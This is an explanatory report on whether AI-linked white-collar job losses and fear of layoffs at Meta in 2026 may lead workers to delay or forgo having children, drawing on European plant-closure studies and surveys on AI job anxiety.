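The estimated shortfall depends on which years set the trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier estimate by the Burning Glass economist Levanon, put it at about 3 million, or 8%. He used growth between 2015 and 2019, when employment in finance, information, and professional and business services rose by 1.9% a year. Those were good years, whereas the period from 2005 includes the deep recession of 2008. If growth had slowed to 1.4% a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, his shortfall would be about 1.9 million. He thinks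 a temporary cause would have produced a gap that narrowed, but the gap he measured was still widening in early 2026. That is a fair argument against blaming the pandemic alone, but a lasting slowdown unrelated to AI would also widen the gap.

Levanon attributes only 246,000 of the missing jobs to the information sector, the one closest to technology, but that sector is small and its shortfall was also about 8%, so a laid-off technology worker was no better off than one in banking. The November researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of their gap. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) adds that the most threatened jobs are a small share of all employment. However, a healthy job market for nurses and builders does little to help a data scientist replace a Meta salary.

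Experience made a large difference. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees was initially 5 percentage points lower and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Irwin and Brown report that the entry-level share of job postings in the industries that use AI most was 3–8% below its recent average.

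Employment among prime-age workers in roles exposed to AI has stayed largely stable since late 2022, while it has declined modestly among people aged 20 to 24, according to *The AI Jobs Bloodbath That Keeps Getting Postponed*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The paper suggests that companies now prefer candidates who can contribute immediately, which would help most of the people Meta laid off. But stable employment mainly reflects people who kept their jobs, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly others found new ones.

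Even the strongest employers were trying to shrink parts of their workforce. *Google expands voluntary buyouts to 5 countries* (Mion, 2026) reported on 4 November that Google, one of the companies recruiting from Meta, was offering voluntary exits in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland while it spent heavily on AI. People who left Meta's Paris office that winter could have to compete for jobs with people who had just left Google's.

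An employee's expected loss from a layoff is the chance of being laid off multiplied by the income it would cost, so employees with the same pay could have very different reasons to worry. Suppose a senior engineer and a manager each earn $350,000 a year in salary and shares. The engineer has a 10% chance of a layoff over two years and would need two months to find an equally good job, which would cost her about $58,000. The manager has a 30% chance, would need nine months to find a job and would then earn 20% less, so he would lose $350,000 in the two years after a layoff. His expected loss is $105,000, and hers is about $5,800. Severance would reduce both losses, and a visa deadline could make either much larger.

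## Job insecurity and the decision to have children

An average Meta employee has an estimated 10–20% risk of losing their job over two years, and even a risk of that size can be reason enough to put off having a child. Studies in several European countries have measured how job loss affects births, and most found that women who lost their jobs went on to have slightly fewer children. Researchers know much less about births among women who fear losing their jobs but keep them.

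### Why a worker might wait

Parents pay for childcare and a larger home over many years, so a couple that expects to earn less may save before having children or decide to have fewer. Economists call this the income effect. It should be weak if the loss of income is brief and the couple has savings, as many Meta engineers do. It could still be strong for a couple that needs two technology salaries to pay its mortgage.

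Losing paid leave and health insurance matters most around a birth, which is a reason to wait until the risk of a layoff has passed. But someone who expects to lose good benefits within two years might want to have a child sooner, to use them first. That was hard to do in August 2026, because a child conceived that month would have been due around May 2027, just after the months in which Meta usually announced layoffs.

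An employee may also worry about how managers will judge her absence, even if she doesn't believe the claim that Meta penalized leave. She may also fear falling behind colleagues who are learning to use new agents. Luo, Jarosz and Matysiak, who study German workers, argue that constant learning at work takes up time and energy that people could otherwise use to start a family. Waiting to have a child helps little, since the demand to learn may never ease.

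Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer (2008), in *Clash of Career and Family*, give two further reasons for a woman to delay having a child after losing her job. Employers may be less willing to hire a woman who is pregnant or has a small child, so she looks for work first. Pay also rises fastest in the first years of a new job, when she is learning the most, and a baby would slow her progress.

For example, suppose an engineer in a new job can expect her yearly pay to rise by $20,000 after one year, $10,000 after two and $5,000 after three, and then stay level. If she has a baby at the start and progresses at half the speed, she will earn $10,000 less than she otherwise would have in each of the next three years, $5,000 less in the fourth and $2,500 less in the fifth, a total of $37,500. If she waits until her pay has levelled off, the same slowdown costs her nothing.

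Stress may also affect the decision to have children. Tyagi, Brini and Vignoli (2026), in *Job loss and births*, argue that losing a job can weaken the sense of stability and control that people want before they commit to a child. The evidence on health is consistent with this but mostly concerns people who lost a job or never had a secure one. Huttunen and Kellokumpu (2012) review studies that link job loss to worse health, higher mortality and more divorce. Divorce can end a couple's plans to have children. Alderotti, Vignoli and colleagues (2021), in *Employment Instability and Fertility in Europe*, note that people on temporary contracts have worse physical and mental health on average than other workers. Poor health can also keep people out of permanent jobs, so the contracts may not be the cause.

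### Births after a plant closure

Comparing women who lost their jobs with women who kept them could be badly misleading. A woman who plans to have a baby soon may not look for another job, so she will appear in the data as unemployed and then as a mother, even though her unemployment did not cause the birth. Managers may also dismiss people who differ from their colleagues in ways that affect whether they have children.

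Plant closures reduce this problem because everyone loses their job at once, whatever their plans or performance. Researchers can compare these workers with similar people whose employers stayed open. The comparison is still imperfect, since firms that close tend to be smaller and younger than those that survive, and may attract different staff.

Del Bono and her colleagues used Austrian social security records for women aged 18 to 35 who had been in their jobs for at least a year. They compared 8,401 records of women whose firms closed between 1990 and 1998 with 212,738 records of women whose firms did not. They left out women who were already pregnant. To make the groups comparable, they estimated each woman's probability *p* of being in a closing firm, given her work history and other characteristics. They then gave each woman in a closing firm a weight of 1/*p* and each of the others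 a weight of 1/(1 − *p*). A woman in a closing firm therefore counted as 50 people if her estimated risk was 2%, and as 10 if it was 10%. This corrected for the overrepresentation of high-risk women in closing firms.

The two groups had children at similar rates in the 14 years before the closures. Afterwards, the women who had lost their jobs had 1 to 2 fewer children per 100 women over three years and 2 to 4 fewer over six. The published version, Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer (2012), puts the reduction at 5–10%, which is a large effect for a single event. For comparison, another Austrian study cited in the working paper found that an extra year of parental leave raised second births by about 5% over three years.

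Nearly all of the reduction came from white-collar women, higher earners and women who did not yet have children. Births did not change among blue-collar women or the lowest-paid third. Only 36% of the women who lost their jobs were unemployed at any point in the following year, and their pay in new jobs was hardly lower. The researchers also estimated the effect of unemployment separately, using differences between industries, regions and years in how much unemployment followed a closure. They found no sign that unemployment itself reduced births, so having to start again with another employer seems to have been enough to reduce them.

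Finnish data support that reading. Huttunen and Kellokumpu (2016), in *The Effect of Job Displacement on Couples' Fertility Decisions*, followed couples in which one partner had lost a job in a plant closure. Couples had three fewer children per 100 women when the woman lost her job but no fewer when the man lost his, although the family's income fell by more when he did. In the working paper, women's earnings were about 3,900 euros lower in the second year after the loss, and men's were about 6,500 euros lower. If lost income had been the main reason for having fewer children, the men's job losses should have had the larger effect.

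Money probably does matter for some couples, though. In Norway, Tyagi and colleagues found that couples were less likely to have a second child after the man lost his job, partly because of lower income. When the woman lost hers, a couple's chance of having a first child fell by 1.82 percentage points (Hedrih, 2026, *New study reveals how male and female job loss disrupts family planning*), and household income did not explain the drop. Norway replaces much of a worker's lost pay, so it is a good place to look for effects of job loss that have little to do with income.

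The state of the job market also makes a difference. *Job Displacement and First Birth over the Business Cycle* (Hofmann, Kreyenfeld and Uhlendorff, 2017) studied childless German women aged 25 or older who lost their jobs in closures or mass layoffs between 1978 and 2003. Women who lost a job in a downturn became much less likely to have a first child over the next five years, while losing one in an upturn did not change the likelihood. The difficulty of finding another job seems to have mattered more than stigma. Stigma could have produced the opposite result, because employers may suspect that a person who loses a job in good times was a poor worker.

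### Later births or fewer children

If women who lose their jobs only postpone births, the gap in births between them and other women should widen at first and then close as they catch up. In Austria, the gap was wider after six years than after three. Six years is too short to show whether they eventually catch up, because a woman who was 25 when her firm closed was only 31 by then.

The Finnish researchers followed couples for at least 11 years and still found a gap. The women were between 20 and 40 when the jobs were lost, so the youngest could have had more children later. But the working paper found a significant reduction only among women older than 27, who would have been at least 38 by the end, when most had little time left to have more children.

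People who decide to wait can therefore end up with fewer children than they wanted. A woman who waits two years at 29 will probably still be able to have the family she wants, but the same delay at 38 carries a much higher risk that she will not conceive. A couple that wanted two children may also have the first one late and stop there. The Meta employee who gave up on having children while at the company did not give her age, which would greatly affect her chances of having them later.

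### Fear among people who keep their jobs

These studies offer little direct evidence about fear. A woman whose firm has closed knows she has lost her job and can start looking for another, while a woman who expects a layoff doesn't know whether to prepare for one. The Austrian women apparently did not expect the closures. Their birth rate began to diverge from other women's only after the third quarter, about the length of a pregnancy, which suggests that they had not been postponing births beforehand. Meta's staff, by contrast, had read about layoffs for ten weeks before the first wave and expected more afterwards.

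Many women in the comparison groups who kept their jobs probably worried about losing them too, because Finnish unemployment rose from 3% to 17% in less than four years in the early 1990s. If they also postponed having children, the study measured only the additional effect of losing a job, not the effect of the fear they shared with the women who lost theirs.

Fear of layoffs could therefore affect more births than layoffs do, even if it affects each person less. If a company employed 1,000 women who might have children and laid off 150 of them over two years, those 150 would have between four and five fewer children at the Finnish rate. If fear had a quarter of that effect on each of the remaining 850, they would have about six fewer in total, though nobody has measured whether a quarter is right.

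Fixed-term contracts are a closer parallel than plant closures, because the worker still has a job but does not know whether it will last. Alderotti and colleagues combined European estimates of how often people in different employment situations have children. They reported odds ratios, where a value below 1 means a birth is less likely. Each range has a 90% probability of containing the true average.

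| Comparison | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term contract against permanent contract | 0.86 (0.82–0.89) | 0.94 (0.88–0.99) |
| Unemployed against employed | 1.08 (1.03–1.14) | 0.91 (0.82–1.01) |

If 10% of women with permanent contracts have a child in a given year, an odds ratio of 0.86 means that about 8.7% of women on fixed-term contracts do. The link was weaker in studies that accounted for income or the partner's situation, so part of it reflects low pay. Almost none of the studies used a rigorous method for establishing cause, and women who want children soon may try harder to get permanent jobs.

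Evidence from academics is useful because they are highly educated, like most of Meta's staff, and often spend years on temporary contracts before they get a permanent post. FBK's *Stable employment encourages the decision to become a parent* (2026) summarizes an Italian study in which job stability strongly influenced both men's and women's decisions to have a child. However, academics tend to get permanent posts at an age when many people start families anyway, which could make job stability look more important than it is. Greulich and Rendall's *Women's stable employment and first births in Europe* also found that, across 24 European countries, women in stable jobs were more likely to have a first child.

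Contract type is only a rough measure of how insecure people feel. Some people on short contracts are confident of finding another job, while Meta's permanent employees were afraid. Alderotti and colleagues therefore call for more research that asks people directly, an approach for which they cite Michaela Kreyenfeld, among others. Tyagi and colleagues report that in Kreyenfeld's German research, uncertainty reduced births more among highly educated women.

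### When insecurity leads to more births

Losing a job can also make it easier to have a child, because a woman who is out of work gives up no salary by staying at home with a baby. Economists call this the substitution effect. Some sociologists add that a woman who sees little chance of a good career may choose motherhood as a more predictable and respected role.

The higher odds of a birth among unemployed women are consistent with both ideas. The odds ratio was 1.24 in western Europe and 1.17 in the German-speaking countries, but close to 1 in the Nordic countries and 0.95 in southern Europe. However, the employed group includes women on fixed-term contracts, who have fewer children, and this raises the ratios. When Alderotti and colleagues compared unemployed women only with women in permanent jobs, the ratio was 0.98, practically no difference.

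Individual countries do not always fit the pattern. Danish women became slightly more likely to have a first child after losing a job, according to research that Tyagi and colleagues cite. Kristensen and Lappegård's *Unemployment and fertility* found that unemployed childless women in Norway were less likely to have a first child.

Huttunen and Kellokumpu summarize American studies of husbands who lost their jobs, and those results are also mixed. Lindo found that births rose in the first years after the loss and fell in the third to eighth years. The overall decline was small and could have been due to chance, so couples seem to have changed when they had children more than how many they had. Amialchuk used the same household survey and found that a husband's job loss made first and third births less likely.

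The substitution effect is probably weak for someone who fears being laid off but is still employed. She has no extra free time, and having a baby would still interrupt a well-paid job. But if she expects to be laid off anyway, she might decide to have the child now because her career is about to be interrupted regardless.

### Surveys about AI, jobs and children

Fear that AI will take jobs had become common in the United States by 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) described growing concern in the Pew Research Center's surveys. In June, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024, according to *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* (Cross, 2026). Most workers also did not feel secure in their own jobs, according to *Fewer than 1 in 4 workers feel their job is safe*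 (Zillman, 2026), published in April.

*When AI threatens future careers*, a study of university students, distinguishes job insecurity from the threat of replacement by AI, the fear that one's skills and future career will lose value. Meta's staff had reason for both fears, which could affect family plans differently. Someone who fears only for her current job can delay having a child until she finds a safer employer. Someone who fears replacement may think no employer is safe, so waiting may not help. She might give up the idea of having a child, or stop waiting and have one.

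No published study appears to have tested whether fear of AI changes people's plans for children. *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation* (Yamada, Kursim and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how this anxiety affects Japanese workers' motivation, intention to quit and mental well-being. The Washington Examiner's *AI anxiety is undermining families* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of paying parents a baby bonus, argues that AI is already discouraging births, but American births were falling long before most people had heard of AI agents.

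General surveys about having children suggest that insecure work is one obstacle among several. The United Nations Population Fund surveyed 14,000 adults for a 2025 report and found that one in five expected to have fewer children than they wanted. The reasons included cost, insecure work and fear of the future, according to Space Daily's *A UN survey of 14,000 adults* (2026). People may overstate these reasons because blaming the economy is easier than saying they do not want a baby.

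Many people without children don't want them. The sociologist Philip Cohen's *Most Americans who aren’t having children don’t want to* (2026) reanalysed a Pew survey of American adults without children and found that personal preference was their main reason. A low birth rate among technology workers would therefore be poor evidence that they fear losing their jobs. The finding does not contradict the United Nations survey, which also covered people who have or want children.

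*Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities* (Kearney, Wilson and Barson, 2026) surveyed nearly 8,000 American adults, asking them to judge imagined lives whose features varied at random. Never-married adults aged 25 to 34 without children thought a fulfilling career and ample money would add much more to their satisfaction with life than children. People with these priorities are likely to secure a job before having children if they think they have to choose. But the survey did not test what they would do if their job were at risk.

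### How far this applies to Meta

The women who reacted most strongly in Austria and Finland resemble Meta's employees more than the average worker does, because they were well educated or well paid and had careers to lose. In the Finnish working paper, highly educated women had about five fewer children per 100 women. The German result is also relevant, because white-collar hiring was so slow in 2026 that a laid-off technology worker faced something like a downturn.

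Other studies found larger effects among people with less money. In Norway, couples with fewer resources were more likely to have fewer children after a job loss, and research on Germany and Britain that Tyagi and colleagues cite found larger declines among couples with low and middle incomes. Both patterns could be real, since poorer couples may wait because they can't afford a child, and richer ones because a birth would disrupt a valuable career. A senior engineer with large savings and an offer from another company might have neither reason to wait.

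The effect could be stronger in the United States, where workers have less social protection. In the 1990s, an Austrian woman who lost her job after a year's work could remain eligible for parental leave benefits for up to four years if she stayed registered as unemployed. The Austrian estimates therefore leave out most of the harm from losing leave, and they don't measure the effect of losing health insurance through an employer. Austrian law also protected women from dismissal from the time they announced a pregnancy until a month after parental leave, so a woman who feared losing her job could make it safer by becoming pregnant. An American employer can lay off a pregnant woman as long as the pregnancy is not the reason.

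The European evidence also doesn't cover work visas. A Meta employee on a visa might have to leave the country after a layoff, possibly during a pregnancy or with a newborn. That employee could reasonably wait to have children even when the chance of a layoff is too low to worry an American colleague.

Even the largest of these estimates, five fewer children per 100 women, is modest. It implies that most women who lost their jobs had as many children as they would have had otherwise, and most of Meta's staff kept their jobs. The research makes it plausible that fear of layoffs led some of them to postpone having a child, but it gives no reason to think that most did.
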